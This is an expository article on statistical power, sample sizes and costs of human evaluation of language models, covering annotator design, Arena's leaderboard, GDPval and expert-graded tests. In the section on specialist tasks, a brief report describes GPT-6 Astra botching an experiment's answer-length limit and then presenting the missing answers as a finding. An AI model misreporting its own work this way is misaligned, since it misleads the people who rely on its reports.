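This rule limits how often researchers announce a winner when there isn't one, but they can still miss a real winner. Statistical power is the probability of a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. If readers really would prefer the new summary on 56% of articles, a study of 170 articles would have only about 30% power, so it would usually miss the difference. Most researchers aim for at least 80%.

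The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. With one judgment on each of 170 articles, this is a win rate of about 61%.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of people prefer the second. A study that asks 100 people has just over 80% power to detect this preference, and one that asks 25 has about 30%.

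Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72%, choose the same system. If fewer than 72% of people in general prefer the better system, every significant result in its favour overstates its lead. Significant results can also favour the wrong system. If 51% of people prefer one system and researchers ask 100, a significant result takes at least 61 votes for either system, and more than a quarter of the significant results will favour the worse one.

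### The calculation for a choice between two systems

Suppose annotators make *n* independent choices, each about a different article, and the new version's true win rate is *p*. The calculation has four steps:

1. If the versions were equally good, the observed share of wins would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*.
2. For the new version to win significantly in a two-sided test at the 5% level, its share has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations above 0.5, which is 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*.
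3. In fact, the observed share varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It will be above *p* − 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in 80% of studies.
4. Power is 80% when the values in steps 2 and 3 are equal.

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = [(0.98 + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Judgments needed |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 29 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
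| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

For win rates near 50%, the top of the fraction is about 1.4, so *n* is roughly (1.4 / (*p* − 0.5))². Halving the gap between *p* and 0.5 therefore quadruples the number of judgments. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases it by only about a third.

Human evaluation therefore becomes more expensive as the systems being compared get closer in quality. A company that replaces a poor summariser with a good one might see a win rate of 75%, and 29 judgments would be enough. If its next version wins only 52% of the time, it will need about 170 times as many. A big improvement on an already excellent system would still take few judgments to detect, because the number needed depends on how close the two systems are.

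A single improvement this small often isn't worth detecting, but systems usually improve in many small steps. Suppose a company makes ten changes, each of which gives the new version a 52% win rate against the one before. If the gains add up, the last version will beat the first about 69% of the time. The company could confirm the total improvement with about 50 judgments, but would need 4,900 for each change to find out which ones helped.

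Ties increase the number of articles needed. If annotators have no preference on 40% of the articles and the researchers exclude those ties, the study will need about 1,300 articles to get 783 choices.

With yes/no judgments, such as whether an answer is correct, the number needed also depends on how often the two systems succeed on the same questions. In an example from Card and colleagues, the new system gets 2 percentage points more answers right. If the systems agree on 90% of questions, a test with 500 questions has about 25% power, and it takes about 2,000 to reach nearly 80%. If they agree on 97.5%, 500 questions are enough.

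Agreement between the systems matters because only the questions on which they differ show which is better. In the first case, the new system would on average win 30 questions out of 500 and lose 20. In the second, it would win about 11 and lose one, which is much harder to explain as luck.

Researchers have to assume a value for the true difference before they collect any data. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values, perhaps based on a pilot study or earlier results. They warn against calculating power afterwards from the difference the study found, because a small study that happens to find a large difference will then look well designed.

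### Variation between texts and between annotators

When annotators give ratings instead of choosing a winner, researchers also need to know how much the ratings vary. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, split this variation into two parts:

variance of a rating = variance between texts + variance between annotators on the same text

Scores vary partly because a system translates some sentences better than others and partly because two people give the same translation different scores. Wei and Jia estimated both sources of variation from WMT's 2019 ratings of translations into English, which used a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation was 19.3 points between texts and 21.4 points between annotators. Squaring these gives variances of about 371 and 459, which add up to 830.

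If *k* annotators each rate *n* texts and their errors are independent, then:

variance of the average = 371/*n* + 459/(*nk*)

Adding annotators to the same texts reduces only the second term, while adding texts reduces both. So for a fixed number of judgments, one annotator per text is best. The table shows three ways to divide 600 judgments among texts. The standard error is the typical distance between the study's average and the true average.

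| Texts | Annotators per text | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1.6 points |
| 60 | 10 | 2.6 points |

Researchers who insist on three annotators per text would need about 1,140 judgments to match the precision of the first row.

The same is true of choices between two summaries. Suppose that on every article, 55% of readers would choose the new version. If three annotators vote on each article, the new version will win 57.5% of the majority votes. The researchers then need only 349 articles instead of 783, but 1,047 judgments. Now suppose readers always agree, and prefer the new version on 55% of articles. The second and third votes then add nothing, and the researchers need 2,349 judgments to learn what they could have learned from 783.

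The split also limits what better guidelines can achieve. If WMT's annotators had made no errors, the variance would have fallen from 830 to 371, and the organisers would have needed a little under half as many ratings. Wei and Jia also estimated the effect for expert ratings of summaries. Because the experts differed less from one another, eliminating their disagreements would have reduced the number of ratings needed by only about a sixth.

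One judgment per text is best only for estimating an average. To measure agreement, researchers need several people to judge at least some of the same texts. They may also need several judgments of each text to label it reliably, for example to find out which texts contain a rare error.

The rule also assumes that researchers can get more texts. A hospital might have a fixed list of 100 questions and want to know how well a model answers only those. The variance between texts then adds no error, because the questions don't have to represent any others. Only the total number of judgments matters, and any beyond the first 100 must be repeat judgments of the same answers. If the hospital wants to know how well the model would answer patients' questions in general, the variance between texts still counts. With WMT's figures, the standard error could never fall below 1.9 points, however many annotators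 the hospital hired.

### When the same few people judge everything

The calculations so far assume that annotators' errors are independent, but in many studies the same three people judge every text. If one of them prefers long answers and one system writes longer answers than the other, that preference will affect a third of the judgments, and adding more texts won't average it out.

To examine whether typical studies collect enough judgments, Card and colleagues gathered 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large language technology conference. In each, people had rated a new model and the best existing one on a scale such as 1 to 5. Sixty-nine percent of the experiments used 100 or fewer items, and 57% collected three ratings per item. More than a quarter didn't report the number of annotators.

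The researchers then ran a simulation:

1. From several large datasets, they estimated how much ratings vary between people, between items and at random.
2. They generated artificial ratings for two models with a known difference in quality. Every annotator rated every item.
3. They ran a significance test on these ratings.
4. They repeated this 200 times for each design and counted how often the test found the difference.

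In the high-variance setting, which was typical of most of the datasets, three annotators and 100 items had too little power to detect a true difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more annotators per item.

The reason for the poor result is mainly the number of people. Suppose *m* annotators each judge both models' outputs for the same *n* items. Then:

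variance of the difference = *P*/*m* + *Q*/*n* + *R*/(*mn*)

Here *P* measures how much people differ in their preference for one model over the other, *Q* measures how much the gap between the models varies from item to item, and *R* is the remaining noise. With the figures from the high-variance setting, the first term makes up about 86% of the total when three people judge 100 items. Even with unlimited items, those three people could not detect a difference smaller than about 0.18.

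The table applies the same figures to three designs, each of which collects 300 ratings per model. The results are approximate.

| Design | Smallest detectable difference (0 to 1 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 people, who all judge the same 100 items | 0.19 |
| 60 people and 100 items, with 3 people per item | 0.08 |
| 300 people, who each judge a different item | 0.07 |

Dividing the same number of ratings among 60 people instead of three reduces the smallest detectable difference by more than half. Card and colleagues' result is therefore too pessimistic for studies that use a crowd of raters, though it fits those in which three students or colleagues do all the rating. A large pool takes more work to prepare because each new rater needs training.

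Researchers who ignore shared annotators also get p-values that are too low. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this with three datasets in which people judged whether comments or conversations were toxic, unsafe or offensive. They used the human ratings to simulate two models, one that rated as people did and another that did the same but with 30% of its ratings changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would let a test tell the models apart.

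The simulation first drew the ratings for each item separately, as if nobody had rated more than one. With the toxicity data, 500 ratings were enough to find a difference in accuracy, meaning how often a model's most common label matched people's. But people had actually rated the comments in batches of 20, and when the simulation kept these batches together, it needed 2,500 ratings. For another measure of the gap between the models, the number rose from 500 to 1,000.

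The fivefold increase is rough because the researchers tried only nine budgets. The only one between 500 and 2,500 was 1,000, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. People were also labeling existing comments, and the increase may be different when they judge a model's writing.

Pandita and colleagues also describe two earlier studies from 2026 in which adding ratings per item often helped more than adding items. Those studies mostly addressed a different question from the one behind the rule of one annotator per text. Some measures test whether a model reproduces the spread of people's opinions about each item, which a single rating cannot show. In Pandita and colleagues' own results, such measures often worked best with 10 to 100 ratings per item. For accuracy on the toxicity data, one rating per comment was best. On a set of chatbot conversations, even accuracy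 worked best with 40 ratings each, probably because people disagreed so much that one rating often missed the most common answer.

### Treating ratings as measurements

Researchers usually average ratings as if the steps on the scale were equal, so that going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 5. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that scientists have argued about this practice for nearly a century.

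The system with the higher average rating can even be the worse one, as *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows mathematically. Suppose a reader finds texts rated 1 useless and all the others usable, so that ratings of 1 to 5 are worth 0, 10, 11, 12 and 13 to them. System A always gets a 2. System B gets a 1 half the time and a 4 the other half. B has the higher average rating, 2.5 against 2, but its texts are worth 6 on average, while A's are worth 10.

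Treating ratings this way also wastes judgments, according to Howcroft and Rieser (2021) in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* They compared the usual analysis with an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the ratings. The model assumes each annotator has a continuous impression of a text's quality, which a series of thresholds divides into the ratings on the scale. It estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between ratings can differ in size.

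The researchers simulated studies with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and three or ten ratings per item. Each simulated annotator rated only 25 items, which is more realistic than the setup Card and colleagues used. The ordinal model had more power than the usual analysis in every condition, and it had about as much power with 50 items as the usual analysis had with 100. The advantage was greatest when the differences were small and the ratings varied a lot.

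The ordinal model had an advantage because the researchers used ordinal models to generate the artificial ratings. If real annotators treat the steps between ratings as nearly equal, the saving may be smaller. But trying the ordinal model takes little effort, and halving the number of items would save much reading. Pairwise choices avoid the problem of unequal steps because they record only which text the annotator preferred.

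### Small gaps between good systems

Wei and Jia calculated that WMT would need at least 10,000 judgments to detect a difference of one point out of 100, even with perfect annotators who always give a text its correct score. With such annotators, the only variation left is between texts.

They used 95% power, which is stricter than usual. With WMT's 2019 figures, the standard formula gives about 9,700 ratings per system at 95% power and 5,800 at 80%. For real annotators at 80% power, it gives about 13,000.

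WMT collected between about 1,300 and 5,600 judgments per system. By the same formula, 1,300 judgments are enough to detect a difference of about 3 points, and 5,600 are enough to detect a difference of about 1.5. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were all within 3 points of one another, so even one of the largest human evaluations in the field would have had trouble ranking them.

The formula treats the two systems' ratings as unrelated. If both systems translate the same sentences and a hard sentence lowers both scores, comparing the scores sentence by sentence removes some of the variation. This could considerably reduce the number of ratings needed, but detecting a gap half as large would still take four times as many.

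Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, avoided such formulas by drawing repeated samples from real judgments of news summaries. To collect these judgments, they split reference summaries into single facts, and crowd workers checked which facts each system's summary contained. Liu and colleagues then grouped pairs of systems by the difference in their ROUGE-1 scores, which count words shared with the reference.

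For pairs that differed by one to two points, a sample of 100 articles had a statistical power of about 0.20, and a sample of 500 had about 0.50. Reaching 0.80 would take roughly 1,000 articles if power grows as the usual formula predicts. Liu and colleagues found that recent summarization studies typically used 50 to 100 articles, which is enough to detect only differences of more than five points.

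Careless annotation is unlikely to explain the low power, because the crowd workers agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.75). Much of the variation probably came from the articles, since each system does better on some than on others. ROUGE only roughly measures the true difference between two systems, though, so some pairs in the group may have been closer in quality than in ROUGE score.

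### What studies do in practice

Studies still use smaller samples than these calculations require. None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used a power analysis to choose its number of samples.

The sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040. In a pairwise comparison with one judgment per sample, 10 samples are enough to reliably detect a true win rate only if it is about 92% or higher, while 23,040 are enough to detect one of 51%. A paper can describe either result as "people preferred our system", so readers need the sample size to interpret that claim. Mei and colleagues found that 15% of papers left it out.

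Small samples are common elsewhere in AI research too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo found almost no advice on which methods to use with fewer than 100 items, and built a program that selects a method automatically. The program reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

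Better statistics can show how uncertain a small study is, but they can't reveal a difference the study was too small to find. For the company with 170 articles, a 95% confidence interval for the new version's true win rate runs from about 48% to 63%, so the new version could be slightly worse than the old one or clearly better.

Planning a larger study is harder because a power analysis for ratings requires estimates of how much texts and annotators vary, which researchers rarely publish. Card and colleagues had to take their estimates from the few datasets available. Annotator variance also depends on the instructions, which papers often leave out. Researchers will therefore usually have to run a pilot for each new task, since its texts and guidelines will differ.

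## Why a wide range of tasks multiplies the sample

A company with one summarisation program has to plan one study. The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide how many studies to plan, because people use the model for summaries, translations, cover letters, tax questions and a great deal else. The argument that nobody can pay people to test all of this has four steps:

1. A claim that one general-purpose model is better than another is a claim about many tasks.
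2. A result on one task does not settle what people would find on another.
3. Each task therefore needs its own sample, large enough to detect a difference that matters.
4. Researchers can pay for only a limited number of human judgments.

If all four steps hold, researchers have to choose between testing only a few kinds of task and testing many with samples too small to show much. But whether each task needs its own sample depends on what the researchers want to claim, and some claims need far fewer judgments.

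### Results that don't carry over, and budgets that run out

Two models with similar overall scores can still differ on particular tasks. Lee gives an example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

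Results from one way of answering can fail to carry over to another, even when the questions stay the same. In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) gave language models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They compared the option letter to which a model assigned the highest probability with the option it chose when writing an answer freely. The two matched only 43.5% of the time for Mistral 7B, but 84.5% of the time for the largest Llama 2 chat model, so the problem may be smaller in today's much better models. Multiple-choice questions also can't test a model's stories or holiday suggestions, because these have no short list of possible answers.

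Researchers often say they use automatic scores because their budget is limited. *MIDB* (2025) presents a tool for improving machine-made training data in many languages. Seven experts rated samples without knowing where they came from. The researchers say they were "unable to conduct human evaluation for a larger set of languages", and they also used GPT-4o as a judge. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a model for 101 languages, used GPT-4 as a judge alongside human annotators and compared the model with two earlier ones in ten languages. More money would help in such cases only if the researchers could find raters for each language, since someone who can judge Turkish usually can't judge Telugu.

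Specialist subjects raise the same problem. RAND, an American research institute, says it compared automatic graders because expert grading is expensive and slow. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oncologist's time can cost up to $500 an hour, and that some labelling tasks take several hours.

### The budget for 50 tasks

Suppose a developer wants to compare two models on 50 tasks by overall preference alone, and to detect a true win rate of 55% on each task. One task needs 783 judgments for 80% power, so 50 tasks need 39,150. If each judgment takes five minutes, the annotation takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years for one full-time person.

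Running 50 tests also raises the chance of a false result. If the models were equally good at everything, each test would still have a 5% chance of showing a difference between them. On average, 2.5 of the 50 tests would show a false difference, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each task then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false winner at or below 5%. A win now has to be 3.29 standard deviations above an even split instead of 1.96. Putting this into the earlier formula gives:

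*n* = [(1.645 + 0.84√(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 1,704

That makes about 85,200 judgments for 50 tasks, or 7,100 hours.

Researchers who can tolerate a few false winners can collect fewer judgments by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false winners among all announced winners, here to 5%. Its threshold depends on how many tasks show a difference. If the models really differ on ten of the 50 tasks, the study needs about 1,220 judgments per task.

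| What the developer wants to detect on each of 50 tasks | Judgments per task | Total | Hours at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 75% win rate, no correction | 29 | 1,450 | 120 |
| A 55% win rate, no correction | 783 | 39,150 | 3,300 |
| A 55% win rate, Benjamini–Hochberg, ten real differences | 1,220 | 61,000 | 5,100 |
| A 55% win rate, Bonferroni | 1,704 | 85,200 | 7,100 |

Even the largest of these studies, with 80% power on each task, would miss an average of ten out of 50 real differences.

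People who look through all 50 results and report whichever ones stand out need to apply the correction. Someone who cares about a single task and chose it in advance does not, so a hospital that wants a model only for discharge letters can ignore the other 49 tests.

The first row of the table shows that 50 tasks are affordable when the differences between the models are large. The argument from task coverage is strongest for comparisons between two good models, or two successive versions of one model, because the differences are likely to be small.

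### When one average is enough

A developer may only want to know which model people prefer on average, over a fixed mix of tasks. For each judgment, researchers can pick a task at random from the mix, pick a request for that task, and ask one person to choose between the two models' answers. If the new model's average win rate is 55%, it has a 55% chance of winning each judgment, whether the mix contains two tasks or two thousand. The calculation is the same as for a single task, so 783 judgments are enough. At five minutes each, they take 65 hours.

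With 50 equally common tasks, that is only about 16 judgments per task. Dividing the judgments evenly among the tasks makes the average slightly more precise than sampling requests at random, because a random sample can include too many requests from tasks that suit one of the models.

Each task therefore needs its own sample for claims about each task, but not for a claim about the average. A developer may need only 783 judgments to say that "people prefer our new model," but needs many more to say that people prefer it "at everything from poetry to tax advice."

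The average can hide large losses. Suppose the new model wins 60% of the time on 40 of the tasks but only 35% on the other ten. Its average is still 55%:

(40 × 60% + 10 × 35%) / 50 = 55%

With 16 judgments on each task, the study will probably not identify the ten bad ones. If the new model's true win rate on a task is 35%, it still has about a one-in-six chance of winning at least half of the 16 judgments and looking no worse than the old model. A significance test on that task alone would detect the loss only about 13% of the time.

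### Who chooses the mix

The average also depends on how much weight each task gets. If the ten tasks on which the new model does badly make up 60% of people's requests, its average win rate falls from 55% to 45% and the old model is better overall, even though the results on each task are the same.

Researchers disagree about which weights to use. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose the tasks in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, by economic size. They took nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, then selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each.

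Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI's effects are spread very unevenly across the economy. Their test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. Both ways of choosing tasks are reasonable, but for different purposes. An economist might want to know how much of today's work a model can do, while an investor might care more about the most valuable uses.

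GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on Kan and colleagues' test, but they describe it as bad at software engineering. A software company should therefore look at the software engineering result, which is based on only some of the 206 tasks.

If researchers publish their results for each task, readers can apply their own weights without collecting new judgments. The new average will be less precise if it depends heavily on tasks that had few judgments. In the example, the ten bad tasks have only about 160 judgments in total, so giving them 60% of the weight raises the standard error of the average from 1.8 to 2.4 points.

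### Borrowing information from other tasks

Researchers don't have to choose between one overall average and 50 separate studies. If a model does well at summarising news in Spanish, it will probably do well in Portuguese too, so results on one task are evidence about similar ones. A statistical method called partial pooling uses this evidence. It estimates each task's win rate as a compromise between the task's own result and the average of all tasks:

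estimate = *w* × (result on this task) + (1 − *w*) × (average of all tasks)

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*m*)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true win rates across tasks, σ is the standard deviation of a single judgment on one task, and *m* is the number of judgments per task. If tasks differ a lot or each has many judgments, *w* is close to 1 and the other tasks hardly affect a task's estimate.

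In the example with 40 good tasks and ten bad ones, τ is 10 percentage points. For win rates near 50%, σ is about 50 points, so with 16 judgments per task, *w* is about 0.39. Pooling reduces the typical error for one task from about 12.5 points to about 8, which would take 41 judgments per task without pooling.

The method saves judgments by assuming that no task is very different from the rest, so it works worst for unusual tasks. A task with a true win rate of 35% will on average get an estimate of about 47%, which looks like a small weakness. Researchers can reduce this problem by pooling only similar tasks, such as translations with other translations. But they have to decide beforehand which tasks are similar, and a wrong grouping can hide the failures they are looking for.

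### More tasks or more items per task

A list of 50 tasks is itself a small selection from everything people ask a general-purpose model to do. If researchers want to generalise to that wider range, they also have to consider which tasks happened to be on the list. Suppose they pick *T* tasks at random and collect *m* judgments on each, with every judgment on a different item. Then:

Var = τ²/*T* + σ²/(*Tm*)

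The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from the choice of items and annotators. Adding tasks is therefore better than adding judgments per task, for the same reason that adding texts is better than adding annotators per text.

The table divides 800 judgments in four ways, using a τ of 10 points and a σ of 49.

| Tasks | Judgments per task | Standard error of the average win rate |
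| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 16 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 4 | 1.9 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1.8 points |

With only ten tasks, the standard error can never fall below 3.2 points, even if the researchers collect a million judgments on each.

The formula leaves out the work of preparing a task, such as writing guidelines, finding suitable annotators and running a pilot. If this takes a cost of *C* per task and each judgment costs *c*, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to collect about this many judgments per task:

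*m* = √((*C*/*c*) × (σ²/τ²))

If preparation takes ten hours and a judgment takes five minutes, *m* is about 54. One judgment per task therefore makes sense only when a single general instruction, such as "choose the answer you prefer", works for every task.

Tasks are also hard to sample at random when no complete list of them exists. A developer can sample from its records of user requests, but these reflect only current users. If people have stopped asking for things the model does badly, the records will contain few such requests.

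### What Arena's volunteers can settle

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best counterexample to the claim that human judgments are too expensive. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for both being bad. Visitors provide these judgments in exchange for free answers, so Arena does not have to pay them. Its creators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). By the spring of 2025, the total was close to three million.

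A program turns the votes into a rating *R* for each model. In the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A 35-point gap corresponds to a 55% win rate, and a 100-point gap to 64%.

The ratings also let Arena compare models that have rarely been paired. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A would usually beat C. This takes far fewer votes than testing every pair directly. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so 240,000 votes would come to fewer than 200 per pair, enough to detect a difference only if one model wins about 60% of the time or more. The method assumes that one number can describe how good each model is. If a model wins on code and loses on poems, its rating depends on how often visitors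 ask for each.

Arena also publishes separate rankings for common kinds of request, such as coding and creative writing, so its votes support some claims about individual tasks. Models are harder to rank on rarer tasks, which receive fewer votes. If 1% of requests concern contract law, three million votes would include about 30,000 on that subject. Each vote compares two models, so 240 models would average about 250 votes each.

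The larger problem is that visitors vote without guidelines and nobody asks them to check facts. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which human evaluators often favoured longer and more fluent answers even when these contained factual errors. Arena can estimate how much length and formatting sway visitors and subtract the effect, but this doesn't show which answers were true. However, in Chiang and colleagues' check, experts agreed with visitors' votes roughly 72% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. Visitors were only somewhat less reliable than experts on the requests in that sample.

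Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a different criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies:

- Developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.
- Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, by the researchers' estimate, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%.
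- Developers can train on this data. In one experiment, doing so raised a model's win rate on Arena-style requests by up to 112% in relative terms.

Choosing the best of many private tests can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good versions each get 3,000 votes, each measured win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and the highest will on average be about 1.8 percentage points too high. This adds around 13 rating points, which could easily change the order of closely ranked models.

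Arena's team disputed some of the paper's figures and replied that every developer may submit models for testing, that a developer who submits more isn't treating others unfairly, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public can't use. Their reply has some merit. If Arena collects new votes on the chosen version after its release and counts only those, the advantage from luck disappears.

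However, new votes don't remove the advantage of tuning a model for Arena's visitors. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. The experimental version's rank may have accurately reflected visitors' preferences, but it was a poor guide to the model that developers would be using. Arena changed its rules afterwards.

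These criticisms concern bias and access, which more votes would not fix. Arena probably has enough votes to show which of two public models its visitors prefer on their own requests. The votes are much weaker evidence about which model gives better medical advice, because most visitors can't tell which advice is better.

### Tasks that only specialists can judge

The budget of five minutes per judgment was for work that an ordinary reader can assess. Many tasks that people now give to models take much longer to check, and only someone who does that kind of work can check them.

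Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt per task. Epoch graded the results against a rubric of requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

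One of the failures shows why the graders had to know the field. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, and a crowd worker might well have found the report convincing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, and that none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of test scores, so even a top score didn't mean that a model could do the job.

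A test with 11 tasks can detect only large gaps between models. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of 6 points. A gap of 20 points would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 5 points easily could be.

Epoch also changes its tasks as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. This keeps the test focused on work models can't yet do, but removing an easy task lowers the average, so scores from before and after such a change aren't directly comparable.

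GDPval covers far more kinds of work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and experts graded 220 of them, five per occupation. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a few. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in a spreadsheet, using a price list and international health standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

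People from the same occupation compared each model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok, for example, sometimes mentioned its own name. Reviewing a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages, though they say this probably understates the cost of such experienced people.

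Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each result. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At 109 minutes each, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The real total was probably lower, because 109 minutes is the time for a grader's first review of a task, and later reviews of the same task should be faster.

This is a good sample for the average over 220 tasks but a poor one for any single occupation. The nine comparisons per task make the result for that task more reliable, but each occupation still has only five tasks. If a model were exactly as good as human nurses, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five nursing tasks and the same chance of losing all five. The two-sided p-value for five wins is therefore 6.25%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level when each task counts once.

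To detect a 55% win rate in each of the 44 occupations, without correcting for multiple tests, researchers would need 44 × 783 = 34,452 reviews, each of a different task. At GDPval's rates, this would take about 62,600 hours and cost about $3 million. A leading AI company could afford that once, but creating the tasks would probably be harder. Researchers would need 26 times as many tasks as GDPval has, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours. Each GDPval task also went through an average of five human reviews before use.

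A win rate gives every loss the same weight, however serious it is. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The experts most often judged it usable but not as good. They called roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning the work could cause serious harm if used, for example through a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings they preferred the model's work, which fits the graders' modest agreement of 71%.

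In medicine, rare failures can matter more than the average. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote separate rubrics for the conversations, with 48,562 different criteria in all. The doctors wrote the criteria once, and a language model applies them to each new set of answers.

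If doctors did the grading themselves and needed 30 seconds per criterion, they would take about 400 hours to grade one model. That would cost around $200,000 at $500 an hour, which Unell and colleagues give as the upper end for oncologists, though most doctors would cost less.

Because HealthBench can grade many answers cheaply, researchers can also have a model answer each question several times and count only its worst answer. This matters because a patient with chest pain gets one answer, which may be the worst one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were a third lower than their averages. The models were still unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information.

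## What it costs to repeat a human study for every new version

If doctors graded HealthBench answers themselves, they would have to grade a new set of answers for every new model, because their grades apply only to the answers they read and a changed model writes different ones.

Suppose an annotator gives the translation "The boy walked his pet yesterday" a 4 out of 5. The developer then changes the program, which now produces "The boy took his pet out yesterday". The 4 doesn't apply to the new sentence, so somebody has to read and rate it. BLEU needs only the stored reference translation, so a developer can score the new sentence and thousands of others within seconds.

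Developers can reuse old judgments of outputs that stay the same. If a model answers "Canberra" both before and after a change, the answer is still right. But two versions of a model will rarely write the same 300-word summary, so people usually have to judge the new one.

### The calendar of a study

Developers can also keep some of the preparation, but not the most time-consuming part.

| Stage | Work | When a new version arrives |
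| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines | Define the criterion and write examples | Reuse them, unless the model makes new kinds of mistake |
| Pilot | Try the guidelines on a small sample and revise them | Usually skip it |
| Recruitment | Find annotators, agree on pay, get any ethical approval | Replace anyone who has left |
| Training | Have annotators practise and discuss mistakes | Train the newcomers |
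| Collection | Have annotators read and judge the outputs | Start again |
| Checks | Look for careless work, measure agreement, analyse the results | Start again |

Even a small study takes days. For *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had three English teachers rate 400 short stories. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, while a language model answered the same questions in a few hours. Rehiring the same people saves time, but Chiang and Lee warn that people are likely to judge differently the second time they do a task.

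Developers may compare several versions of a model in a single day while training it. Reiter expects many quantitative results to become dated quickly as companies release newer models.

### Twenty versions against one baseline

Suppose a developer wants to compare each of 20 candidate versions with the current model. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 783 judgments per candidate, or 15,660 for all 20. At five minutes each, that is about 1,300 hours of work. At $16 an hour, the rate paid in the study of generated interfaces, the work would cost about $21,000.

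The 1,300 hours of judging would take one full-time annotator about 33 weeks. Ten would need a little over three weeks, and a hundred could finish in two days. The developer pays for the same number of judging hours in each case, plus training. At two hours per person, training adds 20 hours for ten annotators and 200 for a hundred.

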